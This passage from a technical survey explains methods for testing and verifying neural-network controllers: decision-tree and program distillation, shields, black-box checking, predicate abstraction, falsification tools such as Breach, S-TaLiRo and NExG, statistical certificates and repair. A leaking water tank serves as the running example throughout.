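Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, reduce this danger by also collecting data from the tree's own runs. Their algorithm, VIPER, has four steps:

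1. Run the network in a simulator and record its action in every state it visits.
2. Train a tree on these records, with more weight on states where a wrong action would cost a lot of future reward.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree visits.
4. Add these records to the others, repeat from step 2, and finally keep the best tree.

If the tank's simulator includes the inflow, the level soon rises above 3 when the two-leaf tree controls the tank. The network's action above 3 is x − 3, and adding a third leaf with this action makes the tree an exact copy of the network.

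The weights in step 2 keep the trees small. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAGGER, an older algorithm without the weights, needed 7,967. VIPER's trees still do not give the best possible trade-off between size and performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). The table shows the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted.

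| Task | Nodes | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small input changes leave the action unchanged |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The paddle never misses the ball |
| Cart and pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

For Atari Pong, the check took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, checking a network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

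The toy Pong example is the closest to test generation. The team knew the game's equations of motion, so they could unroll the game and the tree together for up to 40 steps and use Z3 to search for a run in which the paddle misses the ball. Z3 found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in simulation. The team repaired the tree by adding one node, and Z3 then proved that it never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

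The original network did not lose from that starting position, so the test had found a fault in the tree but not in the network. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the network has other faults. The proof applies to the running system only if the tree replaces the network, as they intend.

Replacing the network with a tree can be a good choice when the tree performs as well, as in the first three tasks. But the tree needs inputs it can split on. The Pong tree reads seven numbers, such as the ball's position, which someone has to extract from the image first.

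### Programs that come with a proof

A short program can also imitate the network. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distilled a driving policy into such a program and proved that small changes in the car's position on the track lead to only small changes in steering. The original network, which included three layers of 600 units, was too large for the verifiers of the time.

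In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) search for a program and its safety proof together. The user supplies a template, such as a weighted sum of the state variables. A random search adjusts the weights until the program acts much like the network on simulated runs, with a large penalty for unsafe states. For a pendulum, the resulting program was −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity.

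An optimiser then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate that proves the program safe. If it finds none, the tool halves the region of starting states and tries again. Once it has a proof for one region, Z3 looks for a starting state that no proof covers yet, and the tool builds another program around that state. The final controller switches between the programs. A starting state that Z3 finds this way may or may not lead to a failure, but a tester could still try the network from it.

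The method produced a safe program for all 15 systems in the experiments, taking 41 to 1,217 seconds for each. The networks that these programs imitate failed in simulation on eight of the 15. This is direct evidence that we can infer little about a network from a proof about the program distilled from it. The table lists six of the systems. Its last two columns show how many steps each system takes to settle, first with the network under the program's supervision and then with the program alone.

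| System | Variables | Programs combined | Network failures in 1,000 runs | Supervised network | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 1 | 371 | 694 | 1,135 |

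Because the programs are slower, Zhu and colleagues keep the network and use the program as a shield. At every step, the shield predicts the next state. If the network's action would take the system outside the region the proof covers, the shield uses the program's action instead. On the pendulum, 65 interventions in five million steps prevented all 60 failures. The proof then applies to the deployed system, provided that the plant model used for the predictions is accurate.

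Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that distillation works well only if the network's training objective agrees with safety. They found that when a network is also trained for other objectives, distillation often fails to produce a verifiable linear controller. They therefore build their shields with standard control theory and ignore the network, which let them verify systems with more than 800 dimensions. This is sensible for a shield, but a controller that does not imitate the network cannot be used to predict where the network fails.

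### Learning a finite machine from queries

Black-box checking needs neither the network's weights nor the plant's equations. It treats the closed loop as a box that takes a sequence of inputs and returns a sequence of outputs, and it learns a finite machine that behaves the same way. The loop runs as follows:

1. Run the real system on selected input sequences, and build a machine that reproduces the outputs.
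2. Check the machine against the temporal formula with a model checker.
3. If the model checker returns a counterexample, replay it. A real violation is the wanted test. Otherwise, use the replay to correct the machine.
4. If there is no counterexample, look for inputs on which the machine and the system differ. Correct the machine if any turn up, and otherwise report that the system meets the requirement.

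Suppose the tank with the learned controller starts at level 3, the inflow at each step is either 0 or 0.5, and we record only whether the level exceeds 4.5. The level can take infinitely many values, but a four-state machine reproduces these outputs exactly.

| State | Levels | Next state, inflow 0 | Next state, inflow 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | A | B |
| B | 3.5 | C | C |
| C | 4 or 4.5 | D | D |
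| D | above 4.5 | D | D |

The model checker finds the path from A to D and returns inflows of 0.5, 0 and 0. Replaying these inflows gives levels of 3, 3.5, 4 and 5, so the violation is real.

Step 4 is the weak point. If the learner has tried only sequences of one or two inflows, it has never observed a high level, and its machine has a single, non-failing state. The comparison then has to find a three-step sequence that starts with 0.5. If the inflows are 0 and 0.01 instead, the shortest failing run takes eight steps, which random trials could easily miss.

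*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) improves step 4 by searching for differences on inputs that bring the system close to a violation. Waga tested the method on a simulated automatic transmission, with the throttle either closed or fully open and the brake either off or fully on at each of 30 steps. The table compares his tool with Breach, which searches by simulation, and gives the number of requirements for which each tool found a violation, averaged over ten runs.

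| Type of requirement | Requirements | Waga's tool | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below a limit | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Speed is above a minimum in third gear | 5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Speed stays low early on, or is high at a given later time | 9 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Engine speed never drops sharply in one step | 6 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| A newly selected gear stays engaged for a while | 12 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Speed stays limited for a while after being low | 36 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

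For the 36 requirements in the last row, Waga's tool took about 8 minutes and Breach took about 36 minutes, because Waga's tool can check one learned machine against many formulas, while Breach starts again for each. Breach could use any throttle and brake values, so it had a larger space to search. The learned machines had between 20 and about 1,900 states on average, depending on the requirements.

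A machine learned for one set of requirements is unreliable for checking others. Waga checked ten machines from the last row against four new formulas. The model checker returned 34 counterexamples, but only five were real violations when he replayed them. Most of the others came close to a violation, so they could still be good starting points for further search.

The transmission has no neural controller, and the model checker, LTSMin, is not an SMT solver. One could add a neural controller and substitute an SMT solver without altering the loop, since the learner uses only inputs and outputs, and a finite machine is easy to write as a transition relation. How a large network would affect the size of the machine remains an open question. The machine also covers only the chosen input values, so it contains no information about, say, a half-open throttle.

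### Grouping states

Predicate abstraction keeps the real network but avoids unrolling it. The tester chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, and groups together all states with the same answers. For the tank, the predicates x ≥ 3 and x > 4.5 give three groups: low (below 3), high (3 to 4.5) and overflow (above 4.5).

For every pair of groups, the solver then checks whether some level in one group and some permitted inflow lead to the other group in one step. Each query contains only one copy of the controller. With the hand-written controller, neither the low nor the high group leads to overflow. This result restates the earlier induction proof.

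With the learned controller, the high group leads to overflow. The tank may start at 3, which is in the high group, so the requirement appears to be violated after one step. As with the regions for the lidar robot, the solver searches for a real run along this path. It finds none, because the level can rise only from 3 to 3.5. The groups are therefore too coarse.

A refinement step splits the group that caused the error. Only levels above 3.5 can overflow in one step, so the tester splits the high group there. The new path goes from the lower part to the upper part and then to overflow, but no real run starting at 3 can follow it. After another split separates 3 from the levels just above it, the shortest path from 3 has three steps. The solver then finds a real run, which is the earlier one with a single inflow of 0.4.

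*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Vinzent and colleagues applied predicate abstraction to neural policies in 2022. They tested the method on AI planning problems, to which they added unsafe conditions and actions with several possible outcomes. It did better than ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy and so includes actions the network would never choose. It also handled more of the problems than bounded model checking or listing every state.

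According to the review, the method needs the network's weights and a formal model of the plant, and most of its optimisations work only for ReLUs. The user also had to supply the predicates, which can take a lot of work. Choosing them is difficult because n predicates can create up to 2ⁿ groups, but using too few leads to spurious paths. A later paper by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, which Wu and colleagues cite, combines the method with counterexample-guided refinement, the general name for the splitting procedure above.

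*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a related idea for policies that choose actions at random. Its groups are polyhedra, regions with flat sides. For each group and action, a mixed-integer program finds the lowest and highest probability with which the network chooses that action anywhere in the group. Refinement splits groups into smaller ones to tighten these limits. Unlike the method for the tank, it follows the groups for a fixed number of steps, so it does not cover longer runs.

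### Learning the plant

Sometimes the plant is the difficulty, because nobody has its equations. A tester can then fit a model to recorded runs, generate a test from the model and replay it. If the test is spurious, the replay becomes new data for the model.

In the leaking tank's failed replay, each level is 0.02 lower than the equation predicts from the previous level. The tester adds this leak to the model and solves again, and no longer needs a margin.

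Most plant models need more than one number corrected. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) learn the whole equation in two stages. They first train a neural ODE, a small network that calculates how fast each state variable changes. The engineer can write any known physics into the equation, so the network only has to learn the rest. Symbolic regression then tries many short formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines, and keeps one that reproduces the recorded runs well.

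The test system is a magnet that floats above a coil. A neural controller sets the current in the coil so that the magnet follows a reference position. The learned formula takes the reference as its input, so it replaces the whole closed loop, including the controller. This avoids encoding the controller, but a violation in the formula does not show whether the controller or the plant caused it.

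The table shows how many of ten searches succeeded and how many experiments on the simulated magnet the successful ones took on average. FReaK was the strongest of the other tools overall. It also learns a surrogate, but a linear one that a mixed-integer solver can search. It has two columns, one for runs where it could choose the shape of the reference signal and one for runs where it could not.

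| Requirement | Kötz and colleagues | FReaK, free shape | FReaK, fixed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles to within about 3% of the reference | 10 of 10, 3.0 experiments | 10 of 10, 2.0 | 10 of 10, 37.2 |
| Magnet settles to within about 4% | 10 of 10, 2.4 | 10 of 10, 30.9 | 10 of 10, 534.0 |
| Magnet rises above 3.2 at first, then settles near 2 | 6 of 10, 4.8 | 10 of 10, 192.3 | 10 of 10, 165.3 |

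These are very few experiments, which matters when each one uses a real machine. But the comparison is rough because Kötz and colleagues took the other tools' results from a 2024 competition and stopped their own searches after ten experiments. That limit may explain some of the four failures on the last requirement.

They search the formula with SNOPT, an optimiser that improves a run step by step until no small change helps. It can miss violations, and it never returns "unsat". When a search needed more than one round, it was usually because SNOPT had failed to finish, not because the formula was wrong. A tester could try dReal on the same surrogate instead, but its "unsat" would apply only to the learned formula.

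### When the surrogate has no failing run

A test that fails on the real system is valid however crude the surrogate was. A poor surrogate wastes replays, but it cannot make a passing run fail. Waga's five confirmed violations are therefore valid, even though 29 other counterexamples from the same machines were wrong.

If the solver finds no failing run, the quality of the surrogate decides what the answer is worth.

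| Surrogate | What follows if it contains no violation |
|---|---|
| Decision tree or program | The tree or program is safe if it replaces the network. Nothing follows for the network. |
| Learned machine | Nothing certain, unless the tester knows a limit on the number of states in the real system and tests the machine thoroughly up to that limit. |
| Groups of states | The network is safe in the given plant model, for as many steps as the groups cover. |
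| Learned plant model | Nothing certain, because the real plant may behave differently where there are no data. |

The groups give the strongest result because they include every run of the original model, along with some that the model cannot produce. Waga notes that a learned machine's result would be a proof if there were a known limit on the number of states, but that no such limit is available for most physical systems.

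A tester can get a similar guarantee for a distilled tree with one more query, which checks whether the tree's action and the network's differ by more than 0.1 at any level between 0 and 4.5. The query includes only one copy of the network. For the two-leaf tree, the solver can return 4, where the tree drains 1 and the network adds 1, an error that did not show up in the runs without inflow.

If the query is unsatisfiable, the tester adds an unknown error between −0.1 and 0.1 to the tree's action at every step. As with the bounded error in the plant model, an "unsat" then holds for the network too, but the added error also produces more spurious tests. The tester cannot check a learned plant model in the same way, because the real plant has no formula to compare it with.

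## Searching by simulation instead of solving

A tester can also run the controller instead of encoding it in a formula. A falsification tool picks an input, simulates the closed loop, and calculates the robustness value of the requirement on the resulting trace. It uses this value to pick a better input and stops when the value becomes negative. The network can have any size and any activation function.

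Two well-known tools of this kind are Breach, which accepts requirements in STL, and S-TaLiRo, which accepts them in the related metric temporal logic. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) describes the loop in Breach. A generator turns a few parameters into an input signal, a simulator produces the trace, and an optimiser proposes new parameters that should lower the robustness value.

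### One round on the tank

A three-step test of the tank's learned controller has the parameters x(0), w(0), w(1) and w(2). Suppose the tool starts with a level of 1 and an inflow of 0.2 at every step, then tries changing one parameter at a time.

| Change | Levels | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2.2, 3.2, 3.6 | 0.9 |
| x(0) = 1.5 | 1.5, 2.7, 3.2, 3.6 | 0.9 |
| w(0) = 0.4 | 1, 2.4, 3.2, 3.6 | 0.9 |
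| w(1) = 0.4 | 1, 2.2, 3.4, 4.0 | 0.5 |
| w(2) = 0.4 | 1, 2.2, 3.2, 3.8 | 0.7 |

The optimiser raises w(1) and w(2) to their limit of 0.5. The levels are then 1, 2.2, 3.5 and 4.5, and the robustness value is 0, which the requirement still allows. No small change lowers it further. From any level between 2 and 3, the network fills the tank to 3 before the inflow arrives, so x(0) and w(0) have no effect on the peak unless their sum, currently 1.2, exceeds 2.

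Tools therefore mix small steps with random jumps. On this tank, about 24% of three-step tests violate the requirement if the tester draws the four numbers uniformly, so four or five random runs are usually enough to expose a controller this bad without a solver.

### Where the search stalls

Flat regions like this one often come from the way the robustness value is defined. "Always" takes the smallest margin along the trace, so a change anywhere except at the worst moment doesn't affect the value. Eddeland and colleagues test an additive alternative, which combines the margins p and q of two satisfied conditions into 1/(1/p + 1/q). On the tank, the first test then scores 0.384 and the test with w(0) = 0.4 scores 0.378. This difference guides the optimiser in the right direction, towards a higher first inflow.

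However, the additive value can rise when a run becomes much safer for a long stretch but slightly more dangerous at its worst moment, and the optimiser then moves away from the violation. In experiments by Eddeland and colleagues, the better of the two definitions depended on both the model and the requirement.

Signals with different units cause a similar problem. One of their example requirements limits a car's engine to 5,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and, in high gears, its speed to 200 km/h. Suppose a run peaks at 4,900 rpm and 120 km/h. The margins are 100 and 80, so the robustness value is 80, and the optimiser tries to raise the car's speed even though the engine is within 2% of its limit. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.02 and 0.4, so the optimiser tries to raise the engine's rpm instead. An SMT solver avoids this problem because it treats the two limits as separate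 inequalities and never compares their margins.

Narrow triggers are harder to repair. Suppose a requirement on the tank applies only when the inflow is exactly the same three times in a row. A random draw almost never produces this, and the robustness value doesn't help if the tool assigns the same fixed number to every failed equality, as the tool used by Eddeland and colleagues does. They can multiply the trigger's value by a constant so that the optimiser tries to make the trigger true first, but the scaled value is still the same for every failed equality. For a solver, the trigger is two equations, w(0) = w(1) and w(1) = w(2). A tester who notices the problem can help the search by using one parameter for all three inflows.

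Engineers sometimes create flat regions by accident. In Simulink, a common modelling tool, they often express a requirement as a signal that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A formula about that signal has only two robustness values, while the same requirement written in terms of engine speed and road speed has many.

### Searches designed for neural controllers

According to *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024), researchers had made only a few early attempts to falsify systems with learned controllers. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021), Song, Lyu and colleagues built a benchmark for this and evaluated existing falsification methods on it. The methods failed on several of the systems with learned controllers, which suggests that tools developed for conventional controllers need some adaptation.

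FalsifAI also uses information from inside the network. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), an outer loop keeps a queue of promising inputs, ranked by a coverage measure that takes time into account. An inner loop takes one of these inputs and searches nearby for signals with lower robustness values. If an input increases coverage without lowering robustness, the tool keeps it for later.

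The tank shows why this could help. On the plateau, the second ReLU is inactive at step 1. A test with x(0) = 2, a first inflow of 0.1 and none afterwards gives levels of 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4. Its robustness value of 1.1 is far worse than 0, so an ordinary local search would discard it. But the second ReLU is now active at step 1, and a measure that records when each unit is active would count that as new. From here, a small increase in w(0) raises the last level by four times as much, and at w(0) = 0.5 the tank reaches 5.0. Ordinary neuron coverage would not reward the test, since the plateau run has already activated both units at some point. Recording when units are active requires access to the network's internal values, which a plain falsifier does not need.

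Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, use sensitivity instead. Their method learns how far the starting state must move to shift a later state by a given amount. When the tank's level is above 3, for instance, the learned controller doubles differences at every step, so raising the level three steps later by 0.8 takes a change of only 0.1 at the start. The search works like this:

1. Simulate a run, and choose a target state inside the unsafe region.
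2. Measure the gap between the target and the state that the run reaches at the chosen time.
3. Use the learned sensitivity to move the starting state so that the gap should shrink.
4. Simulate again, and repeat until a run enters the unsafe region or the simulations run out.

If the sensitivity were exact, each round would shrink the gap by a fixed factor. Goyal and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds for a learned approximation, until the gap reaches a small size that depends on the approximation's error. The proof assumes that runs from different starts neither merge nor separate too quickly, and they warn that the method can fail badly on chaotic systems. The tank's learned controller also breaks this assumption, because all levels between 2 and 3 lead to the same next level, so no sensitivity can be used to determine which of them a run came from.

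NExG was compared with S-TaLiRo on systems with two to six state variables and neural controllers of up to ten hidden layers. The unsafe regions were mostly small boxes, often 0.05 wide in each direction. For some of the systems, the table shows averages over 250 searches. S-TaLiRo could use up to 100 simulations per search and NExG up to 50.

| System | Variables | S-TaLiRo: simulations | S-TaLiRo: robustness | NExG: simulations | NExG: robustness |
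|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH-1 | 2 | 12 | −0.01 | 3 | −0.01 |
| ARCH-4 | 3 | 39 | 0.008 | 17 | −0.005 |
| ARCH-8 | 4 | 76 | 0.005 | 22 | 0.005 |
| ARCH-9-I | 4 | 88 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.005 |
| ARCH-9-II | 4 | 95 | 0.031 | 3 | −0.016 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 81 | 0.009 | 4 | −0.01 |

A positive average means that some searches ended without a violation. NExG does much better with four variables, but these counts leave out its preparation. For each system, the team first simulated 40 runs and ten close neighbours of each, 440 in total, and trained the sensitivity network for 8 to 14 minutes. For a single requirement, S-TaLiRo's 100 simulations are therefore fewer than NExG needs in total. NExG's preparation is worthwhile when a tester has many requirements for the same system, because the learned sensitivity does not depend on the requirement. However, NExG handles only requirements of a simple form,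 such as never entering a region during a given interval.

The two searches can also be combined. In one case where S-TaLiRo had found no violation in 100 simulations, Goyal and colleagues gave its best run to NExG, which found one on the fourth simulation.

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has separate categories for falsification and neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers the falsification tools. In that year's neural-network category, four tools, including CORA and CROWN-Reach, worked on 12 benchmarks. These tools mainly compute sets of reachable states to verify safety. Because each category has its own tools and benchmarks, a good result in one does not show how a tool would compare with those in the other.

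### Dividing the work between solver and search

It makes sense to combine a solver, which is good at choosing among branches, with a search, which can handle complicated physics. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) does this for a hand-written controller whose plant model is a neural network, the reverse of the arrangement in most work on learned controllers.

The tool first uses Z3 to find the lowest and highest output that each path through the controller's code can produce. With k paths and H steps, there are kᴴ possible sequences of paths, which the tool arranges as a tree. It then calculates bounds on the robustness value for each branch. If the lower bound is positive, every run on that branch is safe, and the tool discards the branch. S-TaLiRo then searches the remaining branches.

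This saves work only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues replace ReLUs with Bernstein polynomials, which are easy to bound, in both the plant model and the network that calculates the robustness value. With ordinary ReLU networks, the tool could rule out almost no branches and reached the three-hour limit. Unguided S-TaLiRo also timed out before finding the violations that need a long sequence of paths. The combined tool cut the time to find violations by up to 98% in tests on a water tank with a simple controller and on a car engine.

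Tsujio and colleagues describe RampoNN as sound but not complete. If it reports a violation, a simulated run has confirmed it. If it reports none, the branches it discarded are safe, provided the assumed limit on the plant model's error is correct. It has only searched the remaining branches at random, so they may still contain a failure.

To apply the idea to a learned controller, a tester would treat each phase pattern as a path. For the tank, only the two failing sequences from earlier, LHH and MHH, would remain at depth 3. Within either one, every inflow affects the final level, so a search confined to them never reaches the plateau. A network with hundreds of ReLUs has far too many patterns for a complete tree. A tester could still take the best run from a search, keep most of its phases, and use the solver to change one or two, as concolic testing does for a single evaluation.

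The solver can also handle just the trigger. It looks for a short run that makes the trigger true, and the search then adjusts the remaining inputs. If the trigger is a steady inflow, for example, the solver uses the two equations for it, and the search keeps them fixed. This is most useful when the trigger concerns inputs or simple logic, because the solver's formula may not need to include the network.

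Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia's compositional falsification divides the system at a different point, between a perception network and the rest of the control loop. Searching the space of all images for a crash would be impractical, so the method first finds where an error by the network would matter. Suppose a camera reads the tank's level for the hand-written controller. An overflow can result if the network reads a level above 3 as below 3, because the controller then adds water, but not if it reads a low level as high, because the controller then only drains the tank. The tester therefore needs to search only images of levels above 3 for ones that the network misreads, and then run the whole loop with those misreadings to see whether they cause an overflow.

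The first stage treats the network as able to give any answer, so the formula or simulation stays small however large the network is. Its result depends on how well the tester can describe realistic images, the same difficulty that solvers have with cameras.

### How far a clean random sample can be trusted

Statistical model checking runs the system on randomly drawn scenarios and, if none of them fails, calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. If a controller failed in 1% of all scenarios, the chance that 459 independent ones would all pass is just under 1%. A tester who sees 459 passes can therefore state, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%.

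*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds such a check into training. Its algorithm trains a policy on a limited set of scenarios, then tests it on new ones. It adds any failures to the training set and repeats until the policy passes well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row. This certifies, with 99% confidence, that the policy violates the requirements in at most 1% of scenarios. The requirements are limits on reward and on unsafe states, not general STL formulas.

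They also applied the safety check to 25 published policies for four simulated robots, which other researchers had trained with common algorithms. Only six passed. All four policies for the humanoid robot failed, as did six of the seven for the four-legged "Ant". These policies have high average rewards, so average reward is a poor substitute for testing. Training with certificates takes a lot of computation, though. Training a humanoid policy this way took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or an estimated 10,900 hours on one.

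Curcio and colleagues write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. The certificate supports a weaker claim, as the tank example shows. Suppose the inflow never exceeds 0.22 per step. The learned controller can still overflow the tank within three steps, but only if the level starts at about 2 or higher and all three inflows are close to the limit. About one random test in 24,000 fails, so a sample of 1,000 would pass with a probability of 96%. The resulting certificate that the failure rate is below 1% would be correct, but a solver would still return a failing test at depth 3. A robustness-guided search would probably find one too if it started at a level above 2, because the robustness value falls steadily as the inflows rise.

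The certificate also depends on how the tester draws the scenarios. If storms arrive more often at the real tank than in the simulator, the failure rate will be higher than the certificate allows.

### Retraining on the failures

A failing run shows which situations the controller handles badly, but the training data must also include a better action for them. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) searches for one automatically. It locates the part of the run that violates the requirement and tries to replace the control signal at or before that point. The replacement should raise the robustness value as much as possible while changing the original signal as little as possible.

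In the tank's failing run of 2, 3.5, 4.5 and 6, the network adds 1.5 when the level is 4.5. Draining 1 instead would lower the level to 3.5. The tool would rerun the system with this correction, repair any new violation the same way, and add the corrected levels and actions to the training data. Lyu and colleagues assume that the controller's decisions cause the violations. If the plant cannot recover in time, no replacement action exists.

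Either a falsifier or a solver can do the search, since both can supply a failing run. With a solver, as in Zavatteri and colleagues' work on the household robot, the loop can continue until no violation remains in the encoded problem. If a falsifier is used instead, the loop ends when the search stops finding violations, though some that are harder to find may remain.

A repair can also create a fault elsewhere. Tsujio and colleagues added a safety mode to their engine controller, which removed the first violation, but the tool then found a new one in the switch to that mode. Retraining changes all of a network's weights at once, so it is at least as likely to have side effects. After each round, the tester should rerun the old failing tests and also search again from the beginning.

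### When to solve and when to search

Goyal and colleagues compare two search methods, and Tsujio and colleagues compare guided searches with an unguided one. Neither study tests an SMT solver and a falsifier on the same neural controller, so the choice between them has to rest on less direct evidence. Simple gradient search did well at finding counterexamples in VNN-COMP, but only for single evaluations of a network, without a plant.

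Search is the sensible first choice for most learned controllers. It needs a simulator, which usually exists already because the network was trained in it, but it doesn't require encoding the network or the plant. A failing test has been run on the actual controller, so the failure cannot come from an encoding error, although the simulator may still differ from the real plant. For policies with millions of parameters, camera inputs or long runs, search is the only practical method of those covered here.

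A solver is worth the effort when the robustness value gives the search little guidance, as with exact equalities, on/off signals and long chains of conditions. It is also needed when "no test found" has to mean that none exists up to some depth. Both uses require a small network, a plant with simple equations and a short run. The five-step proof about Aurora gives a rough idea of how large a problem a solver can handle, although newer verifiers may be faster.

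A tester who has both tools can begin with a few hundred random runs and then start a robustness-guided search from the worst of them. If the search gets stuck at a small positive robustness value, the tester can use its best run to choose a starting region and a depth for the solver, which then has a much smaller problem than searching the whole state space. An "unsat" result applies only to that region, so the tester still has to decide where to look next.
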